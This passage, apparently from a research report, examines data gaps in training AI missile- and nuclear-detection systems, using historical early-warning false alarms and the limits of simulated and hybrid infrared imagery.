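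A developer training a detector of nuclear flashes could call this recording an explosion, call it a false alarm or leave it out. Another option is a soft label, which is a probability instead of a yes or no. Borders, Glenski and colleagues (2021), in *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop*, include soft labels in a list of ways to build expert knowledge into AI that looks for secret nuclear weapons programmes. If the developer gives the event a probability *q* of being nuclear and the detector outputs *p*, a standard training penalty is

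−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)].

The penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so training pushes the detector towards the experts' degree of belief. This reflects their uncertainty better than a forced choice does, but somebody still has to pick *q*, and Ruina's panel would have chosen a low number while De Geer and Wright would have chosen a high one.

With only a few dozen real flashes to train on, one doubtful label matters far more than it would among a million. The disputed flash would also help the detector learn how far a signal can depart from the usual pattern and still count as an explosion.

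### New satellites, different images

Albon reports that the Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites, now retired, observed from geosynchronous orbit and detected Cold War missile tests, Iraqi missile launches during the 1991 Gulf War, forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Those recordings would be valuable to a developer, but no satellite now in service produces images quite like them.

Distance accounts for some of the difference. The infrared energy that reaches a sensor falls with the square of the sensor's distance from the missile. A plume directly below a satellite at 10,000 kilometres would therefore appear about 13 times as bright as it would from geosynchronous orbit, at about 36,000 kilometres. With the same optics, a pixel that covered a square about a kilometre wide from the higher orbit would cover one about 300 metres wide from the lower one. Clouds that blend into a single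 pixel from the higher orbit would appear as separate bright patches.

The background also moves differently depending on the satellite's orbit. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit stays above roughly the same longitude, so the land and sea hardly shift from one image to the next. A satellite in a lower orbit passes over the Earth's surface, which makes a stationary fire appear to move, and its software has to distinguish that fire from a climbing missile.

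DSP recordings also contain no examples of the extra clutter that newer satellites receive in an added wavelength band. DSP's main detectors worked at about 2.7 micrometres, where water vapour in the lower atmosphere absorbs most infrared light. That hid much of the sunlit ground and low cloud, but it also hid a missile until it had climbed above the thickest air. The added band reaches the ground, so newer satellites can detect a launch sooner but also receive more clutter.

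Sensors also differ in how often they take measurements. Each DSP satellite spun about six times a minute and observed a given place once per turn. It would measure a missile that burned for one minute about six times, too few to show a rapid flicker. A modern sensor that stays pointed at one area can record many more measurements in that time.

Deng gives a simpler example of the same problem. A drone that flies high takes pictures from steep angles, and these may be largely irrelevant to one that flies low and sees everything from the side.

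Engineers can blur a modern recording, or remove images from it, until it resembles one from DSP, but they can't do the reverse, because no processing can recover a wavelength the old sensor didn't measure. The old recordings still show roughly how long a missile's engines burned and when its stages separated, since those are properties of the missile. The recordings are less useful for teaching a detector what individual pixels look like.

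*BAE Systems-Made Missile Tracking Satellites for Space Force Pass Preliminary Design Review* (Collins, 2026) describes a new American constellation in medium Earth orbit, well below geosynchronous height. As of March 2026, the Space Force expected to launch the first group of satellites late that year and to start receiving ten more, built by a different manufacturer, in fiscal year 2029. Each group will start with no recordings of its own, and if its sensors differ from the previous group's, developers will have to check again whether older examples still help.

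### The other side chooses what to show

A country that tests a missile chooses the weapon, launch site, path and day, and knows that foreign satellites are watching. It usually fires one missile at a time from a familiar range. Recordings of these tests may therefore differ from those of a real attack. Borders and colleagues warn about a similar problem in the search for secret weapons programmes, where patterns found in controlled conditions may not carry over to the many other ways a country could build a bomb.

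The missile that China tested from a submarine in July 2026 took an unfamiliar path. It crossed over island states, whereas American tests from the West Coast to the Marshall Islands do not, said Robert Underwood, who directs a think tank on Pacific island security, according to Eurasia Review. A detector that had learned to treat the usual test corridors as harmless would have had little basis for classifying this launch. A recording of the test adds only one more path to the training set, and it is one that China was willing to reveal.

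New weapons can also break assumptions that held for every earlier example. A hypersonic glide vehicle launches on an ordinary booster, so a detector trained on older missiles would probably recognize the launch. But the vehicle then separates and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere instead of following a ballistic arc, so software that predicts the target from the booster's heading could be wrong by hundreds of kilometres. In 2021, China sent such a vehicle around the world before it glided down towards a target in China, a flight unlike any in the older archives.

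Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle designed to carry a nuclear weapon, is an even more extreme case. President Putin said in February 2024 that its tests were almost complete, according to SIPRI. It has no exhaust plume in the air, so infrared recordings would not help a satellite detect it.

Countries can also cause labeling errors by misreporting what they launched. In March 2022, North Korea announced the successful flight of a new intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-17, and released a film of the launch. South Korea's defence ministry concluded that the missile was an older type, the Hwasong-15, and that some of the footage came from an earlier, failed launch. An analyst who believed the announcement would have labeled the older missile's exhaust as the new one's.

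A country could influence its opponent's training data without touching the opponent's computers. It might include the same unusual pause between stages in every peacetime missile test, then leave the pause out in a war, when a detector that relied on it would do worse. No well-documented public case shows a country trying this against a warning satellite, and test flights are an expensive way to do it. Jamming sensors or planting false records in a dataset, both of which Deng lists as causes of poor military data, may be easier.

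### What the archive leaves out

Storage decisions also limit which recordings are available for training. A warning satellite produces far more images than anyone can study, so an operator may keep full detail only for the moments when the software reported something. The published accounts don't say how much raw data the United States keeps. If it keeps mostly reported events, its archive has few examples of events that the old detection rules missed.

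Suppose 1,000 missiles are launched, 900 with bright plumes and 100 with dim ones. An old rule flags 99 per cent of the bright launches and 40 per cent of the dim ones, and the operator stores only the flagged launches. The archive then contains 891 bright launches and 40 dim ones, so dim missiles are 10 per cent of the launches but only about 4 per cent of the archive.

A new detector that finds every launch in the archive would appear to have a detection rate of 100 per cent, because the archive doesn't include the launches that the old rule missed. If the new detector misses all of those launches too, its true rate is 93 per cent overall and only 40 per cent for dim missiles.

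The negative examples are also selected, because a cloud enters the archive only if it looked enough like a missile to trigger the detection rule. A new detector that uses different cues may raise false alarms on clouds that the old rule ignored, and the archive will have no recordings of those clouds.

The Vela satellites also show the value of keeping records that are useless for a sensor's main job. Besides light sensors, the satellites carried detectors for gamma rays, a kind of radiation that nuclear explosions give off. These detectors stored data when the count rose suddenly, so any burst too faint to trigger them was lost. Some of the records clearly didn't come from nuclear tests, but scientists at Los Alamos kept them. When Ray Klebesadel and his colleagues went back through the files, they found brief bursts of gamma rays from deep space, which astronomers had never seen before.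 They published 16 of them in 1973.

### What would make a dataset representative?

"Representative" has a precise meaning in statistics. Let *x* stand for what the sensor records, such as ten successive images of a bright spot, and *y* for its label, such as "missile" or "not a missile". The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of each combination of recording and label. A dataset is representative in the strict sense if

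P_train(*x*, *y*) = P_use(*x*, *y*)

for every combination, where P_train describes the training examples and P_use describes the cases that the detector will meet. A difference between the two is a distribution shift. No real dataset matches perfectly, so developers need to know what kind of difference they have. The joint distribution can be split in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) P(*x* | *y*).

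The vertical bar means "given". P(*y* | *x*), for instance, is the probability that a spot is a missile, given what the sensor recorded.

**A change in inputs** alters P(*x*) but leaves P(*y* | *x*) the same. For example, an operator might move a satellite to watch a region with more high cloud. The detector would receive more borderline images, but a given image would be as likely to show a launch as before. An archive that stores events according to how bright they look also creates this kind of shift. If the developer knows the chance that the old rule stored each kind of recording, the usual remedy is to weight each example by one divided by that chance. In the example above, the rule kept 40 per cent of dim launches, so each stored one would count as 2.5 launches. The remedy fails for any kind of launch that the rule never stored, because there are no examples to weight.

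**A change in event frequency.** The frequency of each class, P(*y*), changes, while missiles and clouds each look the same as before. Developers often cause this shift on purpose by training on equal numbers of missiles and harmless spots, so that the training set contains enough missiles. Suppose a detector reports 99 per cent of missiles and 0.1 per cent of harmless spots. If half of all spots are missiles, 99.9 per cent of its reports are correct. If one spot in 1,000 is a missile, about half are correct, and if one in a million is, about 0.1 per cent are.

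A developer can correct for this with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds, estimated before the report, that a spot is a missile by the strength of the evidence. The strength here is 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. But the correction also needs a figure for how common missiles are among the spots the system sees in actual use. Past counts provide one for space launches and regional missiles, though a new war can suddenly make it out of date. No agreed figure exists for a nuclear attack.

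**The meaning of a signal can change.** When P(*y* | *x*) changes, a familiar recording needs a different label. For years, an infrared recording of a climbing R-36M, a large Soviet intercontinental missile, meant a weapon test. From 1999, Russia and Ukraine used converted R-36Ms, renamed Dnepr, to put satellites into orbit. Some lifted off from silos at an active missile base near Yasny in southern Russia. A detector trained before 1999 would have classified these launches as missile tests, and nothing in the first minute of the recording would have shown that this label was wrong.

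The three kinds of shift also differ in how easily operators can notice them. Operators can detect a change in inputs without labels by comparing this month's images with those in the training set. They can estimate a change in frequency from the detector's own reports, provided that missiles and clouds still look as they used to. A change in meaning can leave the images unchanged, so operators find it only when somebody establishes what the new events were.

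A large attack would probably bring all three at once. Missiles would rise from places that had never launched one, hundreds would launch within minutes, and launches that would have been tests on any other day would be part of the attack. P_use would then be the distribution for that attack, which nobody can measure in advance. DIU's request for "representative operational test cases" has the same problem. A dataset that matched an ordinary year would contain no nuclear attack, and anyone building one to match an attack would have to assume which attack it would be.

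## What do past false alarms show about gaps in the data?

Early-warning systems have reported several attacks that never happened. Five of these false alarms, between 1960 and 1995, are well enough known to examine for gaps in the data. The systems used rules and thresholds, not learned detectors. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that the American satellites compared new infrared signals with those of earlier Soviet missiles. For each alarm, we can ask whether more recordings, or a simulator built beforehand, would have included the event that caused it.

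| Incident | Cause | In a larger set of recordings? | In a simulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon echoes, 1960 | Natural scene | Yes, within about a month | Only if somebody had thought of the Moon |
| Sunlit clouds, 1983 | Natural scene | Perhaps, after several years | Probably, if the designers had searched for bad Sun angles |
| Norwegian research rocket, 1995 | Real rocket | Only smaller rockets from the same site | The rocket, but not its purpose |
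| Exercise data at NORAD, 1979 | Fault outside the sensor data | No | No, because simulated data caused the alarm |
| Faulty chip at NORAD, 1980 | Fault outside the sensor data | No | Not in a simulator of sensors |

The evidence is better for the American incidents because the US government has declassified memos written within days of some of them. Accounts of the 1983 Soviet and 1995 Russian alarms rely mostly on later interviews and public statements.

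### Moonrise and sunlit clouds

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). Its pulses had bounced off the rising Moon. The radar had reached initial operational capability only four days earlier, going by the date in Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Defense Command study.

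A radar works out distance from an echo's delay, but an echo from very far away can arrive after the radar has sent more pulses, and the computer may match it to the wrong one. If a pulse leaves every *T* seconds and *c* is the speed of light, an object at distance *R* appears to be at

*R* − *k*(*cT*/2),

where *k* is the number of later pulses sent before the echo returned. With a pulse every 37 milliseconds, for example, an echo from the Moon at 380,000 kilometres would seem to come from about 2,900 kilometres, well inside the range at which Thule was looking for missiles.

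Accounts of the response differ. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that people quickly understood the report was false. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers waiting on runways and a phone call that got Holmes, a radar project engineer, out of bed. In a popular version, an officer asked where Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned he was in New York, which made an attack unlikely.

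An online radar museum's page, *BMEWS*, says the angles and speeds of the echoes didn't fit a real threat, but there were so many echoes that they overwhelmed the system. It also says staff shut the doors of Cheyenne Mountain for several hours. That must be wrong, because NORAD's complex there didn't open until 1966, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO.

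A month of recordings at Thule would almost certainly have included radar echoes from the Moon. A simulator would have included them only if someone had added them, which was possible because US Army engineers had bounced radar signals off the Moon in 1946. But under the Air Force's 1957 requirement, as Ray summarizes it, the system had to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, categories that don't include the Moon.

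Engineers solved the problem within weeks. The Moon's echo takes about two and a half seconds to return, so when they expected a moonrise, they switched on a device that changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half. By the time the echo arrived, the receiver had moved to another frequency. They could design this fix without a collection of Moon recordings, but they had to know that the Moon was the cause.

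A natural scene also caused the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. A satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. In later interviews he said that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

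The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds into the satellite's sensor. Soviet designers had anticipated reflections in general and chose orbits from which the satellites watched American missile fields near the edge of the Earth's disc, where a rising plume would stand out against dark space. That September, however, the Sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up so that reflected sunlight still reached the sensor.

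Accounts differ on how much depended on Petrov. Many popular ones say he prevented a nuclear war, while others point out that the alarm also went to higher command and that Soviet leaders would probably have waited for radar confirmation before acting. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, credits Petrov with the reasoning about five missiles but adds that the story is "a bit more complicated".

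The Soviet system had been on duty for about a year, so it had already operated through one autumn. More recordings might eventually have included the reflection, but the alignment was brief and the reflection also needed cloud at the right height. If the alignment lasted ten minutes a day on six days a year, and suitable cloud was present one time in ten, a simulator that picked times and weather at random would produce the reflection about once in 88,000 scenes. The designers could have found it much sooner by searching for the Sun angles that gave the brightest reflections.

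### Real rockets with an unclear purpose

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian radar detected the rocket, which climbed like a missile launched from an American submarine. Russian officers worried that a single missile might explode high above the country and blind Russian radars before a larger attack. They alerted President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, the track showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

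Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. Some analysts consider this the closest Russia has come to launching nuclear weapons by mistake. Others doubt that its leaders ever believed in an attack, and suspect that Yeltsin had political reasons for publicizing the briefcase during an unpopular war in Chechnya.

The rocket that caused the 1995 false alarm was larger and flew higher than the hundreds of research rockets launched from Andøya before it, so a detector trained on those launches would have had no example like it. A simulator could have reproduced the rocket from its published design, and a detector trained on the simulated data might have recognized the timing of its four stages. Recognizing it would have helped because scientists used that type of rocket for research. A test missile would be harder to rule out as a threat, since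 a country can use the same type in an attack.

The United States had a similar alarm in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Launches there were not unusual. But Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the president's national security adviser that one missile's "fan", the area where it might land given the sensor measurements so far, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

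Better training data could have narrowed that fan. Hart and Goldwater identify the missiles as SS-N-6s, which have a range of at most about 3,000 kilometres, and Oregon is roughly 6,000 kilometres from the Kurils. A detector that recognized the type from its exhaust could have ruled out Oregon, but not western Alaska, and it could not have shown from the exhaust alone that the launch was an exercise.

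When a test and an attack produce the same recording *x*, a detector can at best estimate P(attack | *x*), the share of such recordings that came from attacks. More recordings make the estimate more precise, but they don't help distinguish the two cases. Every recording in the archive came from a test or a research flight, so the estimated share is zero. A detector trained on the archive to identify attacks would therefore learn to classify launches from the Kurils or the Norwegian Sea as harmless, including real attacks.

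The missing information was outside the sensor data. In 1995, Norway had given notice of its rocket launch, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crew. It would have been more useful to them than many recordings of other rockets.

### The chip that inserted twos

When American officers thought a warning might be serious, they held a threat assessment conference, a call that brought in senior commanders. Hart and Goldwater list four of these conferences between January 1979 and June 1980. One followed the Kuril launches. Another began when a radar misidentified a spent rocket body, about to fall out of orbit, as a submarine-launched missile. The other two were caused by faults at NORAD, not by anything a sensor had detected.

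One of these faults appeared shortly before 2:30 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. According to the memos that Podvig compared, a Pentagon display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles a few minutes later, followed by 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

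Hart and Goldwater write that staff at the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. It still took about half an hour to end the alert. Podvig finds no good reason for the delay, since NORAD had said several times that there was no attack.

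Investigators blamed a chip costing less than 50 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as an attack warning, but with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

This explanation is probably right but incomplete. Podvig points out that it doesn't account for a display of 9,000 missiles on 28 May or a display of six on 6 June. The Secretary of Defense also told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, according to the National Security Archive.

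The chip was part of the equipment that turned the results of the analysis into messages. Even if a perfect detector had reported zero missiles, the chip would have changed the zeros afterwards, so no recording of a missile, cloud or Moon echo could have helped. Engineers could have found the weakness with a different kind of simulation called fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt messages and check whether the next computer rejects them.

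NORAD's repairs changed how it sent and checked messages. It stopped using blank attack warnings to test the lines and installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts, which it previously couldn't check. It also added a cyclic redundancy check, a short number calculated from each message. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, and if the two numbers differ, the message has changed on the way.

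### A simulated attack on live screens

The other fault, on 9 November 1979, involved synthetic data. Warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board. Wright (2015) recounts in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the warning centre contacted its radar sites, which had detected no attack.

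According to declassified records, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live display. Wright repeats the common story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but NORAD's commander later said that his staff could not reproduce the failure, according to the National Security Archive. He told the Air Force's chief of staff that he didn't know whether a person, a computer or both were responsible.

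Sources also disagree about the date of the telephone call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, links it to the 1979 alarm in his memoir and writes that Brzezinski heard first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 slightly favours the later date, because it consists of twos and zeros like the faulty chip's output, but 250 does not fit that pattern.

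More training data would not have prevented the 1979 alarm. If the simulated attack data entered the system before a learned detector, the detector should report an attack, because its developers trained it to do so, and better training would make it more confident. If the data entered after the detector, the detector would not process them.

Developers who use synthetic data have the same problem on a larger scale. They want simulated missiles to look as real as possible, but the more realistic the missiles look, the harder it is to tell from the data alone that an attack is simulated. So developers need to keep synthetic data away from live systems and mark every synthetic record.

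The surest way to keep tests from causing false alarms is to run them on separate equipment. NORAD had asked for an isolated test computer before the 1979 alarm, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm it got an off-site test facility, which cost $16 million according to GAO. The facility began limited operation in September 1980, too late for the investigation of that June's chip fault. On 6 June, NORAD had tried to reproduce the 3 June fault by running its live system in the same configuration. The fault recurred, and bomber crews started their engines again.

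Marking the data is a second safeguard for when equipment has to be shared or someone connects it wrongly. Every synthetic record can carry a label that stays with it through all processing and appears on the final display. Live sensors can also sign their messages with a cryptographic code that other equipment cannot produce, so that computers reject anything unsigned. The signature must also cover the time of measurement, or an old recording replayed in an exercise would pass as live.

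The detector must not receive the mark that identifies synthetic data as an input during training. Every example of a large attack is synthetic, so a detector given the mark would learn to treat it as a sign of an attack. It would do very well in tests with marked examples but might miss a real attack, which would have no mark.

If a technician stores an exercise in the archive of real recordings, a developer may later train a model on it as a real event. If someone files a live launch as part of an exercise, the developer may treat it as simulated. Recording each example's origin, as DIU wants its vendors to do, makes both errors easier to find.

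### Does every false alarm prevent the next one?

Supporters of machine learning can reply that every false alarm becomes a negative example for the next round of training. Developers can also simulate variations, such as the Moon at other heights or clouds at other Sun angles, so the detector learns more than one exact scene. Engineers already do something similar by hand with traditional systems. Wright says the Moon no longer caused false alarms after the repair at Thule.

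Training on recordings of past false alarms, labelled as harmless, works when the same natural scene recurs. It works less well for real rockets, because a recording of a harmless launch may be identical to one of the start of an attack. It doesn't help with faults outside the sensor data, which require equipment repairs.

It also does not show that the next unfamiliar case is covered. The Moon rule did not help with sunlit clouds, and neither case would have prepared anyone for the chip failure. In a mid-1980s review, GAO found that NORAD had addressed the problems behind its earlier false reports but that "the false events have not stopped". New causes or incomplete repairs could explain this.

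Statisticians can estimate how often an unfamiliar kind of event will occur. Under the Good–Turing formula, the chance that the next event is of a kind never seen before is roughly

*N*₁ / *N*,

where *N* is the number of events recorded so far and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. The five incidents had five separate causes, so the formula gives 5/5, or 100 per cent. That figure is far too high to use as a forecast, because five cases are very few and people remember these ones partly because they were unusual. It does show that the list contains no evidence of causes starting to repeat.

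A full log would be more informative. Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, each called because a sensor had detected something or because staff had changed its setup. Suppose someone sorted them by cause and found 37 causes that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next conference would have an unfamiliar cause would then be 1 per cent. If conferences continued at the same rate, a detector that handled almost everything in the log could still encounter a new kind of event about 25 times a year.

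Unfamiliar events can also be combinations of familiar ones. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 could have gone much worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. A dataset might contain many missile tests and several equipment faults but no test that happened during a fault. Fifty kinds of event make 1,225 possible pairs, and most would never appear in the recordings.

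### Alarms missing from the public list

A count of false alarms can include only publicly known incidents, and that list is still changing. The public did not know about the brief false display of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive obtained a declassified memo. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, a later Archive publication, describes a false report of a submarine missile launched off Oregon. This may be the same event as the alarm over the falling rocket body, since the radar that detected the rocket body was on Mount Hebo in Oregon, or it may be a separate incident.

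Official sources also contradict one another. GAO lists a threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980, but according to a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the response stayed below that level. GAO also lists the Mount Hebo alarm under October 1979, but on the next page attributes the March 1980 alarm to the same radar. A developer who took a label from that page could mark a recording of the March alarm, which involved real missiles, as space debris.

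NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its computers or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, but had kept no records of these failures before June 1980. Little is public about false alarms in China, and most of what is known about Soviet ones comes from officers who chose to talk.

The list also leaves out missed launches, as does an archive of what the old software reported. A missed launch triggers no conference or scramble, so it may go unnoticed unless another sensor detects it.

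## How is synthetic sensor data made, and what does it leave out?

Developers have several ways to make examples of events that are missing from their archives. A physics simulator calculates a whole image from equations. Hybrid data combine a simulated target with a real recorded background. A generative model trained on existing images produces new ones that resemble them. Each method can yield thousands of labelled examples, but the results depend on what the developers assumed or recorded beforehand.

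### From rocket engine to pixel

To simulate a launch, a program first calculates the missile's height, speed and direction at each moment of the flight from the engine's thrust, remaining fuel, gravity and air resistance. A plume model then calculates the temperature, pressure and composition of the exhaust, which change as the missile climbs. Low in the atmosphere, unburned fuel in the exhaust mixes with air and burns. Higher up, the plume spreads out in the thin air.

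Planck's law gives the infrared radiation that a hot object emits at each wavelength. Upadhyay, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis*, build their account of the process on it. For an object at temperature *T*, the radiation at wavelength *λ* is

*L*(*λ*, *T*) = *ε*(*λ*) *c*₁ / {*λ*⁵ [exp(*c*₂/*λT*) − 1]},

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants and *ε*, the emissivity, is 1 for a perfect emitter and lower for real materials. Brightness rises steeply with temperature. At a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres, an object at 1,900 kelvin emits about 18 per cent more than one at 1,800 kelvin, although it is less than 6 per cent hotter. Exhaust gases complicate the calculation because they emit strongly at some wavelengths and hardly at all at others.

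The program next calculates how much of this radiation gets through the air. Engineers often use MODTRAN, a program from the US Air Force and the company Spectral Sciences, which accounts for water vapour, carbon dioxide, clouds and haze. The wavelength matters a great deal. Liu (2021) explains that carbon dioxide absorbs so strongly near 4.3 micrometres that radiation from the ground hardly reaches a satellite, while hot exhaust emits strongly in the same band. A missile can therefore stand out because the Earth behind it looks dark in that band.

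The ground and clouds need a calculation of their own. Upadhyay and colleagues find the temperature of a surface by balancing the heat it gains and loses:

*Cρh* (d*T*/d*t*) = *Q*(internal) + *Q*(sun) + *Q*(surroundings) + *Q*(convection).

The left side is the heat stored in a surface layer of depth *h*, density *ρ* and specific heat *C*. Since the ground stores heat, its temperature at noon depends partly on the weather that morning and the night before. *Incorporation of a time-dependent thermodynamic model and a radiation propagation model* describes a simulator that uses 24 hours of weather history and calculates where objects cast shadows on themselves.

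Finally, the program simulates the sensor. The electrical signal from a detector is

signal = *A*Ω ∫ *L*(*λ*) *τ*(air) *τ*(optics) *R*(*λ*) d*λ*,

where *A* is the detector's area, Ω is the patch of view from which it collects radiation, the two *τ* terms are the fractions that pass through the air and the optics at each wavelength, and *R* is the detector's response. The program blurs the spot over a few pixels, as real optics would, converts the signal into digital counts and adds random noise.

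Upadhyay and colleagues write this equation in a simpler form, which multiplies the plume's total radiation by the effect of the air and the sensor. That works for a source that emits evenly across the band, but it can be badly wrong for exhaust gas. Suppose a plume emits 90 units in one half of the band and 10 in the other, and the air passes 10 per cent of the first half and 90 per cent of the second. The sensor receives 9 + 9 = 18 units. Multiplying the total of 100 by the average transmission of 50 per cent gives 50 units, nearly three times the correct figure.

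Synthetic images don't need to be labeled by hand, because the program placed the missile in the scene and can record its type and exact pixels. The label is certain to match what the program put in the scene, but it may not match what the image shows. If a simulated missile is behind thick cloud, the program may still label the image "missile" even though none of the pixels show one. A detector trained on many such images would learn to report missiles in ordinary cloud, so developers have to decide how visible a target must be before it counts as a positive example.

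### One error in thousands of images

Each step uses the output of the one before it, so an early error affects everything after it. If the flight model makes the missile climb too slowly, it stays in the thick lower air too long. The simulated satellite then detects it too late, even if the plume and atmosphere models are perfect.

Plume models have measurable errors. *End-to-End Differentiable Models and Optimization for Solid Rocket Powered Aircraft* compares one with a published measurement of a solid-fuel plume. The model made the carbon dioxide peak 19 per cent too bright and put the centre of the band near 4.31 micrometres instead of 4.37. The wavelength error could affect a satellite's readings as much as the brightness error, because it moves the radiation towards the wavelengths that carbon dioxide in the air absorbs most. The two errors might partly cancel, so a check of total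 brightness alone could miss both.

Suppose a simulation's only error is that it makes every missile plume 19 per cent too bright. A detector reports anything more than 50 counts above the background, and random noise has a standard deviation of 10 counts. A faint simulated missile averages 55 counts above the background, so the detector reports it about 69 per cent of the time. The real missile would average 46 counts, so the detector would report it about 35 per cent of the time.

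Generating a million more images would not reveal the problem. Random noise averages out over many images, but this error is the same in all of them, so a test on new images from the same simulator would still give 69 per cent.

Engineers can estimate the total uncertainty by varying each input within its plausible range and combining the effects. *Evaluation Of Rocket Plume Signature Uncertainties* does this for the exhaust of a small solid-fuel rocket, taking the square root of the sum of the squared effects. For example, independent uncertainties of 20, 15 and 5 per cent give a total of about 25 per cent. The temperature of the aluminium oxide particles in the exhaust was among the inputs with the largest effects. These particles are one of the main differences between solid-fuel missiles and the kerosene-burning rockets that dominate recent launch recordings.

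The need for speed also limits accuracy. The *PRSM Product Sheet* (2012) describes plume models for the US Missile Defense Agency, ranging from the most detailed available to simplified ones that run in real time. A developer who needs millions of images will probably choose a simplified one. In AGI's *Sensor Scene Generator*, a commercial program, users can represent a plume either with Planck's law or with a table of its brightness at each wavelength. Planck's law alone gives a smooth spectrum without the bright bands of exhaust gas, so a detector that compares brightness at two wavelengths could learn the wrong ratio.

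Some published comparisons of simulated and measured data are encouraging. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2009) report in *Modeling and simulation of infrared radiation from rocket plume at boosting stage* that their simulated brightness curve was very similar to one measured by a satellite. But a match for one rocket is weak evidence that a simulator will be accurate for a different fuel or an unusual flight path, so it needs checking for each use.

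### Adding a missile to a real background

Clouds and coastlines are hard to simulate well, and satellites have already recorded enormous numbers of them. Hybrid data take advantage of this:

image = real background + sensor response applied to simulated target + noise.

The middle term converts the missile's radiation into a blurred spot in the sensor's units. Suppose this spot adds 80 counts to its brightest pixel. Over a calm sea, the background averages 1,000 counts and varies from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 10. The spot is eight standard deviations above the average, so a rule that reports anything at least five standard deviations above it will catch the missile. At the edge of a cloud bank with the same average, the standard deviation might be 100. The same spot is then only 0.8 standard deviations above the average, and the rule will miss it.

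If the developer kept the threshold that worked over the sea, 1,050 counts, about 31 per cent of the cloud's pixels would exceed it, assuming the cloud's brightness followed a bell curve. That is about 81,000 pixels in a 512 by 512 image. A learned detector may do better by using the spot's shape and motion. A developer can test this with hybrid data by putting the same missile into both scenes.

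Several public datasets use this method. *Dense Nested Attention Network for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2021) describes NUDT-SIRST, whose developers used a neural network to identify the type of background and used the result to help choose a suitable target size. They added the target to the image, then adjusted the target's brightness and blurred its edges. *Background Semantics Matter* (2024) describes DenseSIRST, whose developers built a library of small targets from real infrared images and used it to create crowded scenes.

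IRSatVideo-LEO is the closest public match to missile-warning data. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) lists it as 200 satellite videos with 91,021 frames and 218,038 targets, including manoeuvring aircraft and missile spots. The backgrounds are real satellite images, but the satellite's motion and the targets' paths, appearance and brightness are synthetic. One real dataset that includes rockets is much smaller, with 1,053 images from 14 videos.

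IRSatVideo-LEO has only about 2.4 targets per frame, far fewer than a mass attack might produce. A newer satellite dataset, IR-SatDense, has many closely spaced targets on 2,154 real backgrounds, but it consists of single images. A developer could learn about motion from the first and crowding from the second, but neither shows hundreds of missiles climbing at the same time.

Bouwmans and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 papers and blamed the field's slow progress partly on the lack of a single large, realistic dataset with accurate labels and balanced coverage. Researchers also test on hybrid data. *FeedbackSTS-Det* (2026) describes IRSatVideo-LEO and a second dataset with synthetic noise as widely adopted benchmarks, so a high score on either partly reflects performance on synthetic data.

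The simple formula has several gaps:

- **Hidden targets.** It adds the missile's 80 counts even when thick cloud should block them. A better version multiplies the target by the fraction of its radiation that gets through, which means the developer has to know the cloud's height and thickness.
- **Saturation.** A 12-bit detector cannot record more than 4,095 counts. On a sunlit cloud at 4,050 counts, the missile can add only 45, however bright it is.
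- **Noise counted twice.** A real background already contains the sensor's noise. Adding the full amount again makes the noise about 1.4 times as large, when only the small extra noise from the target belongs there.
- **Events already in the background.** A real image may contain an unreported launch. The developer's program would label those pixels harmless.

The background and target can also come from different sensors. If the target is sharper than the cloud around it, a detector can learn to detect sharpness instead of missiles.

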